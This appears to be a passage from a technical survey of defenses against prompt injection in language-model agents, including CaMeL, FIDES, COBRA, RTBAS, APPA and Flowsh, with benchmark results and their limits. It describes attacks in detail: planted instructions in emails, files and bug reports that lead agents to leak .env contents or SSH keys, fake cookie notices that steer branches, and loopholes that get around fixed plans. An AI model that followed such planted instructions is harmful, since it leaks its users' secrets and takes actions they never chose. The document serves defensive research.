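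These figures are rough, since the software that matched actions to steps agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed no better with each other. An agent can also have good reason to leave a bad plan. But nobody was attacking these agents, so a plan that is only part of the prompt is unlikely to hold against an attacker. The measure also allowed extra actions, which are what an attacker wants to add.

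When software carried out a fixed plan instead, it kept the steps in order by design. This also raised success on the household tasks for all three models, by 1 to 36 percentage points. Revising the plan after each step raised success further, but an agent that revises its plan after reading untrusted results loses the protection of a fixed plan.

*PlanGuard* (2026) enforces a plan from outside the agent. An ordinary agent reads untrusted text and proposes tool calls, while a separate planner makes its own list of calls from only the user's request and the tool definitions. Software compares each proposed call with that list.

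A plan can also give up a dangerous tool partway through, in case a misled model requests extra calls. Dongol used machine-checked proofs to find when it must do this. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then gives up its permission to send messages. An instruction in the email could make it send the secret before it gives up the permission. Giving up the permission between the two reads protects the secret but not any private data already in the agent's memory. To protect that data too, the agent has to give up the permission before it reads the email, and then it can't send a reply.

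### Plans written as programs

A plain list of calls can't express a decision or a loop. In the design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute, the model writes a short program instead. For the schedule, it might write something like this:

```python
schedule = calendar.read(today)
body = quarantined_model("Turn this into a short email", schedule)
email.write(body, "john.doe@company.com")
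```

The second line calls a quarantined model. John Doe's address is still safe and the text of the email still isn't.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Suppose the program has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message:

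1. The interpreter reads the channel and tags the result with its sources and with the people who may read it.
2. It asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and stores the answer in a variable. The address came from the channel, so its tags record that.
3. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, a Python function that examines the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

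A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block this message, because anyone in the channel could have supplied the address. The same kind of check would catch the altered meeting notes that defeated Willison's design.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they differ from the capabilities in Hardy's repaired compiler. A classic capability points to a resource and lets its holder use that resource. A CaMeL tag is attached to a piece of data and records where it came from and who may read it, so it is a label in the usual sense. Having Bob's tagged address doesn't give the program permission to write to him. The interpreter already has that permission, and the policy determines whether the interpreter may use it for this call. If the developer writes no policies, the tags don't restrict anything.

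### What the plan stops without the tags

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the 144 attacked cases in AgentDojo's banking environment into two groups. In 97, the attack needs a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. For example, the attacker wants a payment but the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the user's own task may already require the calls the attacker needs.

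Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on these tasks with two models. With its policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed 37.5% of the user's tasks with either model. With the policies off, it completed 66.7% with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5, and only five of 622 attacks succeeded. These tests show more clearly how much the policies reduce task completion than how much they improve security.

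Two of the five successes came from a loophole. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had to write the plan without seeing the file's contents, so it wrote a loop that could run any of the tools, depending on the file's text. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose the agent's actions, even though the agent stuck to its plan.

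### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues give a formal definition of the tasks that cause this difficulty. Let *d* be one possible state of the user's emails, files and other data, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task in that state. A task is data-independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every possible *d*. In other words, at least one sequence of tool calls, ending in a reply, works whatever the data turns out to be. A task with no such sequence is data-dependent.

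Summarizing three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data-independent. The agent always reads the emails, has a quarantined model summarize them, and sends the result, so the privileged model never needs to see the text. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's user tasks by hand:

| Environment | Data-independent, no quarantined model needed | Data-independent, quarantined model needed | Data-dependent |
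|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About a fifth of the 97 tasks are data-dependent. In a similar example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to read her top three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. A fixed list of calls would either always create an event or never create one.

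A program can handle this with a branch. It has a quarantined model check whether there is a request. If there is, the model extracts the details and the program creates the event. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, can do something similar by showing the planning model only the yes-or-no answer. With either approach, a stranger could still put a false meeting on the calendar.

Branches help less when the data could require almost any action. If the user asks the agent to complete everything on today's to-do list, the program needs a branch for every kind of item that might be there, and anyone who can add an item can trigger the matching branch. CaMeL's loop over all the tools is the extreme case, since it can handle any file but gives the file's author as much control as an ordinary agent would.

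### Steering the agent into a branch

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that screens are predictable enough that even agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking can follow a fixed plan. These agents seem especially unsuited to fixed plans because they normally look before every click. The researchers had a model write a complete program in advance, with branches for situations such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

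The researchers used 109 tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved. With fixed plans, the agent solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts.

An attacker can exploit all these branches. Many plans begin by closing any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen returned the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering because the agent takes a branch that was already in its plan.

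*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 attacks of this general kind. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the agent with fixed plans and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent, so control-flow integrity gave almost no protection against them.

Their remedy, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees the screen. The limits can cover the websites the agent may contact, the tools it may use and the values it may send. Software checks outgoing web requests and MCP calls instead of clicks, since the same click could open a tab or confirm a payment. COBRA blocked every attack in the researchers' own benchmark and kept 97% of the utility on tasks without attacks. It also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks on four published benchmarks. Those results are more informative because the researchers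 designed their own benchmark around COBRA's protections.

COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for a branch is true, so an attacker can still influence which of several permitted outcomes occurs. If the user's permission for an action depends on something that only untrusted content can show, COBRA is meant to ask the user before it commits to the plan.

### Plans that pass between agents

Control-flow integrity can also fail when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents. The user asks the main agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, and the main agent puts a summary of them in its instructions to a notification agent. One record contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

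The first two agents follow their plans. But the notification agent treats the instructions it receives as a trusted user request, so its privileged model reads the planted text and adds an email to its plan. Each agent has control-flow integrity on its own, but the system as a whole doesn't.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, has an agent send its instructions and data separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. The researchers divided the tools in each AgentDojo environment among several agents and ran all 949 attacked cases with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separate CaMeL agents, and never with multi-CaMeL.

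On another benchmark, running each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because a model that writes its whole program in advance can't inspect the output first.

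### Repairs and additions to CaMeL

CaMeL's interpreter can fail to record where information came from. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a variable `rich` starts as true, and the program sets it to false if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, that assignment never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag `rich` as depending on the balance. If the program then sends an email only when `rich` is true, the email reveals that the customer is rich. An attacker who can't influence the program would need luck for it to contain this pattern, but a policy can't catch the leak without the tag.

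Information can also leak without appearing in any argument. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that visits a website as many times as a secret number, so the site's owner can learn the number by counting visits. They suggest limiting such loops or asking the user to confirm them. Their other main proposals are:

- *Prompt screening.* Software checks the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, for suspicious links and phrases.
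- *Output auditing.* Another check looks for planted instructions in the agent's replies.
- *Risk tiers.* Reading public or openly shared data needs only a basic check, changes to the user's own files may need confirmation, and irreversible or external actions need full checks and the user's approval.
- *A verified language.* A small, formally specified language replaces Python, so that researchers can prove what its programs can't leak.

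Tallam and Miller don't test whether these changes stop attacks. Screening and auditing also depend on recognizing malicious text, which CaMeL was designed not to rely on.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before its security agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT turns the program into a diagram of its possible states and searches every path for one that disconnects a computer without approval. It gives any such path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

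### Can a general-purpose agent have guarantees?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current kinds of language models. Better training and detection make attacks harder but not impossible. The researchers point out that image-recognition models are still vulnerable to deliberately altered images after more than a decade of work. A guarantee requires that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action after the agent reads it. The researchers accept that this restriction prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

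A low attack success rate can't provide the guarantees Beurer-Kellner and colleagues were talking about, though one could argue that guarantees matter less as models become harder to fool. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. But the attacks weren't adapted to these models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating GPT-5.5's result as general robustness.

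Foerster and colleagues instead argue that many tasks only seem to depend on the data, and that better models will be able to plan for more of them. The two strongest models had smaller losses under multi-CaMeL, which fits this view. Better planning would make fixed plans useful for more tasks, but the extra branches need their own limits because of branch steering.

Garby and colleagues' reply is the most direct challenge to the argument. They built a programming language for agents and proved that its labels control the flow of information in every program written in the language, including those a model generates while the agent runs. Their agent, Randori, can mark chosen untrusted values as trusted, but its model must write these exceptions into the program before seeing any untrusted data. Randori completed between 64.6% and 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, depending on the model, and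 two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

The proof doesn't guarantee that an exception is wise. In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without exceptions, Randori blocked this attack, but it couldn't pay a legitimate bill from a file either.

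## Tracking labels on data as it moves through the agent

CaMeL attaches labels to data, but its model has to write the whole plan before it reads any of that data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses labels inside an ordinary agent loop, where the model can choose each tool call after seeing the results of earlier ones. As the agent reads more sensitive or less trustworthy material, software narrows what it may do.

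The general technique, information-flow control, is decades older than language models. *SPA* traces the technique's two halves to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps sensitive data from people not authorized to see it, and the Biba model, which keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs.

### How labels combine

A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label lists who may have influenced it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label at least as restrictive as each of their labels. The join is the least restrictive label that meets this condition.

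For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the two lists of readers. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer the emails in his inbox. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to know them yet. Once the agent has read both, the readers of anything it writes are

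{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

For integrity, the join is the union of the possible writers. Suppose Alex and Priya can edit a budget, while Priya and Marco can edit a list of suppliers. A summary of the two documents could reflect something that any of the three wrote:

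{Alex, Priya} ∪ {Priya, Marco} = {Alex, Priya, Marco}.

One list shrinks and the other grows because losing a reader and gaining a possible writer both make data more restricted.

Many systems use just two levels of each kind, public or secret and trusted or untrusted, which gives four labels. Data may flow from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted, but not back. Two of the labels have no order between them. A password file is trusted and secret, and a stranger's bug report is untrusted and public, so neither label is more restrictive than the other. Their join is untrusted and secret. Security researchers call a set of labels with this kind of order and join a lattice.

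### Labels compared with capabilities

Labels, like CaMeL's tags, limit where data may go and what it may influence. Unlike capabilities, they don't give anyone permission to use a resource. Even if Alex's agent held a capability for emailing Marco, the label on the sales figures would prevent it from sending him those figures.

Labels also leave ambient authority in place. The program that runs FIDES is still signed in as the user and can email anyone whenever the labels permit it. But labels do protect against the attacks that Rajani and colleagues found capabilities couldn't stop, in which a deputy uses a permission it properly holds but lets the attacker's data determine the result.

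### The context label

FIDES gives the developer's instructions and the user's request the least restrictive label, trusted and public. Each tool labels its own results, either as a whole or field by field, so the date of an email can be trusted even though its text isn't. FIDES also keeps a context label for the whole conversation, which is the join of the labels on everything the model has seen.

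Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a conversation influenced a model's output. FIDES therefore counts all of them as influences and gives each tool call the context label. Before running a call, FIDES compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the tool's policy. The result inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

The context label can become more restrictive during a run but never less. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced FIDES as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, shows how this works against an attack. A stranger's bug report on GitHub tells the agent to read `.env`, a file of secrets, and post its contents as a public comment. The model falls for it:

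| Action | What the software does | Context label afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the user's request | Accepts it | Trusted, public |
| Read the bug report | Allows it | Untrusted, public |
| Read `.env` | Allows it | Untrusted, private |
| Post a comment | Refuses, because the tool accepts only public data | Untrusted, private |

If the report had told the agent to overwrite a file, the software would have blocked that too, because the tool for writing files doesn't accept calls from an untrusted context. But the agent also can no longer make the harmless correction the user may have wanted. FIDES tries to avoid this by not raising the context label unless it has to.

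### Hiding only what would raise the label

When a tool result arrives, FIDES checks whether each part would raise the context label. It shows the model the parts that wouldn't, and stores the others in variables, showing the model only the variables' names. For example, the model might see an email's date but not its text. Once the context is untrusted, hiding more untrusted text would gain nothing, so FIDES leaves it visible.

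As in Willison's design, the model can pass a variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about the variable's contents. Each variable keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for an email while allowing an untrusted body. Unlike the privileged model in CaMeL, the model can also inspect a variable, which reveals its contents to the model and raises the context label.

FIDES can include the type of an answer in its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then let the model act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text.

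For the earlier data-dependent task, in which the agent creates a calendar event only if one of the user's top three emails requests a meeting, FIDES can work like this:

1. The planning model calls `read_emails`. The text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting and requires a yes or no. FIDES stores the answer in a second variable and labels it as an untrusted yes or no.
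3. The planning model inspects the second variable and sees "yes".
4. It has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a third variable.
5. It calls `set_event` with the third variable, without seeing the details.

A policy that requires a fully trusted context would block the last call because the planning model's context contains one untrusted answer, but a policy that permits an untrusted yes-or-no answer would allow it.

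Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. Jacob and colleagues built similar agents, which are better evidence that the approach works.

### Two policies

FIDES relies mainly on two rules:

- *Trusted action.* The agent may make the call only if trusted data alone influenced the decision and the arguments.
- *Permitted flow.* The agent may send data only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

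The second rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. An attacker might still get the agent to send an email, but only with information that the recipients were already allowed to read.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the first rule to actions with consequences, such as clicking a button on a website. For tools that send data, satisfying either rule is enough, so a user can have the agent share a secret with someone new as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision. Researchers call this robust declassification. A developer can require both rules for stronger protection, but this blocks some sharing that the user intended.

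The rules in Costa and colleagues' experiments were weaker than the first rule suggests, because they checked whether the model had chosen the tool in a trusted context but ignored the integrity of the arguments. Under those rules, an agent could send money to an account number taken from a stranger's bill, as long as the planning model never saw the number.

### Explicit secrecy and non-interference

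Costa and colleagues proved that label tracking of this kind can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of steps that the agent actually carried out, and let *g* be the function that turns the stored data before those steps into the stored data after them. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two possible states of the data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

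If the secrets had been different and the agent had carried out the same steps, the public data would have ended up the same, because no step copies a secret into a public place.

The weakness is in the phrase "the same steps", because a secret can also affect which steps the agent chooses. Suppose the user asks the agent to read a confidential sales report and cancel next week's public launch if sales fell. The cancellation contains nothing from the report, but anyone who notices it can guess that sales fell. CaMeL's unlabeled `rich` variable leaked information in much the same way.

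A stronger property, non-interference, rules this out. It requires the public data to end up the same whatever the secrets are, even if they lead the agent to take different steps. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because once the agent had used a tool that might have read a secret, enforcing it would essentially mean banning any tool that might change public data. Explicit secrecy is a reasonable choice for an office assistant, but it is less reassuring if an attacker can watch many of the agent's actions and learn a little from each. The proof also doesn't cover what someone could learn from the timing or size of network traffic.

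### What FIDES has to trust

The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the tools, their descriptions, the developer's instructions and the user's messages can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned tool descriptions and malicious instructions in the user's prompt. A description like the one in MCPTox that tells the agent to read an SSH key would therefore enter the conversation as trusted text.

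Data can get the wrong label because someone forgot to label the tool it came from. In Microsoft's framework, results from an unlabeled tool count as trusted and public, the least safe assumption. Microsoft has asked developers whether to treat them as untrusted instead. That would be safer but would block more calls until someone labeled every tool.

Tools can also remove labels by accident. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with one tool that can send private messages and another that lists sent messages and labels them public. If the agent sends the user a message containing a secret and then reads it back, the secret is now labeled public.

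Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. The client can then track data from one server to another, which MCP's access tokens can't do. But the labels are coarse. The server marks everything from a private repository as private and trusted, even if an employee has pasted a customer's email into a file there. A client also has to rely on the labels it receives, and a malicious server could mark its own results as trusted.

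For servers that don't supply labels, Microsoft suggests inferring them from tool annotations, for example by treating results as untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world. But those annotations also come from the server.

### The 2025 experiments

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Hiding text in variables therefore prevented most of these attacks. The rest succeeded because the model could reveal a variable's contents and then follow the instructions inside. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

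These counts exclude cases that the researchers rejected after reviewing them by hand. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with its checks on. The benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful when the model requests a harmful call, even if FIDES refuses to run it. It also counts attacks that only add a recommendation to the agent's reply, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent.

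The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The experiment shows that the software enforced its rules, but not that developers would label a real system correctly.

The checks had a large effect on utility:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o, no checks | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o, with checks | FIDES, GPT-4o, with checks | FIDES, o1, with checks |
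|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, averaged over the four environments. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the difference was 16 points. The exception was Travel, where FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent because GPT-4o often misused the variables. The checks did not reduce the ordinary agent's score there, since Travel's policies let many tools run in an untrusted context. Switching to o1 removed most of that gap.

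A better model can't recover every task lost to FIDES's checks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES is supposed to refuse any payment the file requests. Even with o1, FIDES's task completion rate was about 23 percentage points lower on average than that of an o1 agent without checks.

In one task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and no untrusted text had influenced the decision, but the agent had guessed without seeing the descriptions, which were the most useful evidence.

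### Giving the model the policies

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, think comparisons like these make labels look worse than they are. In practice, an agent without such protection often has to ask the user before every action with consequences, whereas the 2025 tests let the undefended agent act freely. They instead counted the tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, the same agent with labels and checks 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%.

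Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It uses the same checks as FIDES but tells the model the current context label and each tool's policy. The model must also explain why it needs to read a variable before revealing it. This helped because FIDES's model often revealed text it could have passed along unread, and then couldn't make the calls it needed.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals or endorsements over all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 approvals for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%). But endorsing an email also endorses any planted instruction in it. Kolluri and colleagues assume the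 user will notice such an instruction, but didn't test this with real people.

On WASP, a benchmark of planted instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which also never had to ask for approval. The user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so it didn't need to read the hidden text.

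### RTBAS and other ways to keep the label low

FIDES hides data in variables when it arrives and lets the model decide whether to reveal it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this approach from methods that have a language model judge how information flows. RTBAS, built by Zhong and colleagues, uses this kind of judgment but doesn't depend on it for security.

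Before the agent's model takes each step, RTBAS does the following:

1. A screener marks the parts of the conversation that the next step needs.
2. Software joins the labels of those parts.
3. Software removes everything whose label isn't covered by that join, and gives the model the rest.
4. The model proposes a call. Software checks the call against the policy, using the joined label, and asks the user if it fails.

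Suppose a user has looked at her recent transactions, and the description of one from Mallory contains an instruction to send Mallory $100. The user then asks the agent to send Ben $20. The screener should mark only her request, which is trusted. RTBAS removes the transactions before the model sees the conversation, and the payment to Ben goes through. If she instead asks the agent to repay whoever sent the latest transaction, the screener marks the transactions. The model can then read Mallory's instruction, but the user must confirm any payment.

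Mallory might fool the screener, but she still wouldn't get paid without the user's confirmation. RTBAS removes her text unless the screener marks it as necessary, in which case the joined label becomes untrusted. The screener's mistakes can therefore cause unnecessary confirmation requests or remove information the agent needed, but they can't let a call bypass the policy.

RTBAS also computes a new label at every step, so the agent can return to trusted work after reading something untrusted, whereas in FIDES the context label stays raised.

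Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the conversation and lists the relevant parts. The other uses attention scores from a small open model to estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. An older method found the relevant parts by rerunning the model on different subsets of its input, which took 16 to 64 extra calls with a typical set of labels. The language-model screener needs only one extra call. Even so, tasks in AgentDojo's banking environment took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as without a defense.

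With GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies. It reduced utility under attack by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the other screener. Without attacks, the reductions were 10% and 7.4%, respectively, and in the Slack environment the agent completed only 22% and 33% of tasks. During the tests, RTBAS refused every suspicious call instead of asking the user, so it might do better in practice. It failed to track one possible planted instruction, in text that carried the user's trusted label.

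*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the main agent's label low by sending a temporary copy of the agent to read the untrusted text. The copy's label rises, but the copy can return only an answer in a fixed format, and the original agent keeps its label. As with other restricted answers, the answer can still be false if the text misleads the copy.

APPA also handles tools that read and send data in a single call. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A system that checks only the labels present before the call would allow this, because the ledger's label arrives only after the email is sent. APPA requires each tool to declare in advance what kind of data it will read, and checks that too. No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA, and utility was between 64.2% and 91%. Some of these tests used the researchers'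 own benchmark.

### Labels inside the shell

For a coding agent, labels on tool calls have the same weakness as other checks at that level, because one command can read many files and contact many websites. A cautious system has to assume that every command's output is untrusted and secret. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks what each command does as it runs.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command reads, and adds those files' labels to the command's own label. A network proxy checks this label before it lets any request out. Flowsh keeps changes to files in a temporary layer and applies them only if the policy allows it or the user approves. It also stores labels with the files themselves, so a file downloaded in one session is still untrusted when a later session opens it.

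The researchers tested this with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks of their own and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in the command line. These are the results when the agent couldn't ask for approval:

| Defense | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
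| Labels on tool calls only | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The attacks were much harder to resist than AgentDojo's standard ones because the test gave the attacker complete control over the model's output as soon as the model received a planted instruction. The zeros therefore don't depend on GPT-6.2 Sol's ability to recognize an attack, but the set of attacks was small.

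The office tasks also show that the loss of utility comes from tasks that need both untrusted and confidential data. Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 such runs, compared with all 24 runs in which the required data was either entirely trusted or entirely public. With an approver who made no mistakes, it completed 21 of the 27.

Flowsh could stop the malicious test program described earlier, which sends the user's SSH key to a website when the agent runs `npm test`. Suppose Flowsh labeled the downloaded package containing the program untrusted, and the operator labeled the key secret. When the program reads the key, the command's label becomes untrusted and secret, and the proxy doesn't send the request. But for Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labeled package repositories as trusted. If the package were labeled trusted, the command's label would become trusted and secret, and their policy,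 which allows robust declassification, would let the key out.

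## What these designs cost in tasks, effort and attention

Software that refuses harmful tool calls will sometimes refuse legitimate ones too. Users also lose time to approval prompts, developers have to write and maintain the rules, and many of the designs make extra model calls.

### Honest tasks that the checks refuse

SPA's developers tested the same agent with and without label checks, which is useful for measuring how many tasks the checks stop the agent from completing. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software then works out the label at every step and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break its policy.

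*SPA* reports that, with gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, the fixed plan alone limited attack success to 0.4%, or four of 949 attacks. Adding the label checks stopped those four but lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs before any tool ran.

The test favors the version without labels, so it may make the labels look like a much worse trade-off than they are. The standard attack tries to make the model call tools the attacker chooses, which a fixed plan already prevents. The test hardly covers the attacks that labels are meant to stop, such as changing the account number on an invoice.

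Most of the rejected plans passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted inputs. SPA combines the labels of all the arguments in a call, so if the email tool requires trusted inputs, SPA would reject the earlier example's plan to email the user's boss a summary of a web page. PACT could allow this email because it has separate rules for each argument. SPA also doesn't let the planner try again after a rejection, since repeated attempts could help an attacker find a plan that passes.

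Another test of SPA splits the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, so an agent might fetch an invoice in one request and pay it in the next. SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. In this test, the label checks reduced utility from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. That 0.2% is about two runs, and AgentDojo's scoring counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans.

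Hiding the stored results from the planner lowered utility much less than the label checks did. Without the checks, utility was 62.5% with the results hidden and 65.9% with them shown.

Fixing the plan can itself greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes when those tasks require it to adapt. Li and colleagues, who built PACE, ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, which has many such tasks. Undefended agents completed 63.4% to 74.8% of them, depending on the model. CaMeL completed 3.75% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and none with the other two models.

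### Labels that only become more restrictive

Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file, and the user later asks it to post the lunch menu on a public page. If the earlier conversation is still in the agent's context, the agent is still labeled confidential, and the software blocks the post. Security researchers call this gradual spread of restrictive labels "label creep".

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent can't loosen its label by reading more, because anything new can only remove permitted readers or lower the level of trust. With |*U*| possible readers and |*T*| levels of trust, a label can tighten at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times. In a company with 50 employees and two levels of trust, the maximum is 51 times, after which nobody may receive anything the agent writes.

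AgentDojo probably understates how much work a raised label blocks. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their tests of APPA partly because its tasks tend to end soon after the agent reads something and acts, which leaves little later work to block.

In a group of agents, labels also spread through messages. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this. Each task is a random graph of tool calls, in which an arrow means that one call needs another's output. Most of the experiments use a set of 1,000 tasks with 20 calls each. The simulation divides the calls among five agents and marks some as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or that receives or merely forwards its result, keeps the high label from then on. The measure of loss is

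loss = (calls that introduce the high label or run under it) / (all calls).

The researchers compared nine networks: a mesh in which every agent has a link to every other, a ring, a star with an orchestrator at its center, a hierarchy with managers, and five random networks. Loss fell as density (the share of possible links that exist) rose, with a correlation of −0.96. In a denser network, messages pass through fewer agents, so fewer agents pick up the label.

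The drawback of a mesh is that it has more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise and mention a kind that would need 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. But the five-agent example they tested had a density of 0.7, which is only 30% fewer links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialized agents also reduced loss.

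The simulation ran no language model, and its measure of loss is only a proxy for utility. A call that runs under a high label may still be permitted, so the figures don't show how many tasks would fail. Nine networks are also a small sample for a correlation. The more robust finding is that labels kept spreading even in an ideal network with a direct link wherever the task needed one, so better links alone can't fix label creep.

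### Lowering a label on purpose

The solution is declassification, which means deliberately making a confidentiality label less restrictive. The equivalent for integrity labels is endorsement. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that researchers classify declassification rules by what someone may release, who may release it, where and when. For example, a company might let its finance director release the quarterly total through the press office's account once the markets have closed.

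APPA offers several ways to recover from a refusal. An authorized person or program can permit one exact call without changing any label. A function the operator trusts can produce a cleaned copy of the data with a less restrictive label. The agent can also use the temporary copies described earlier.

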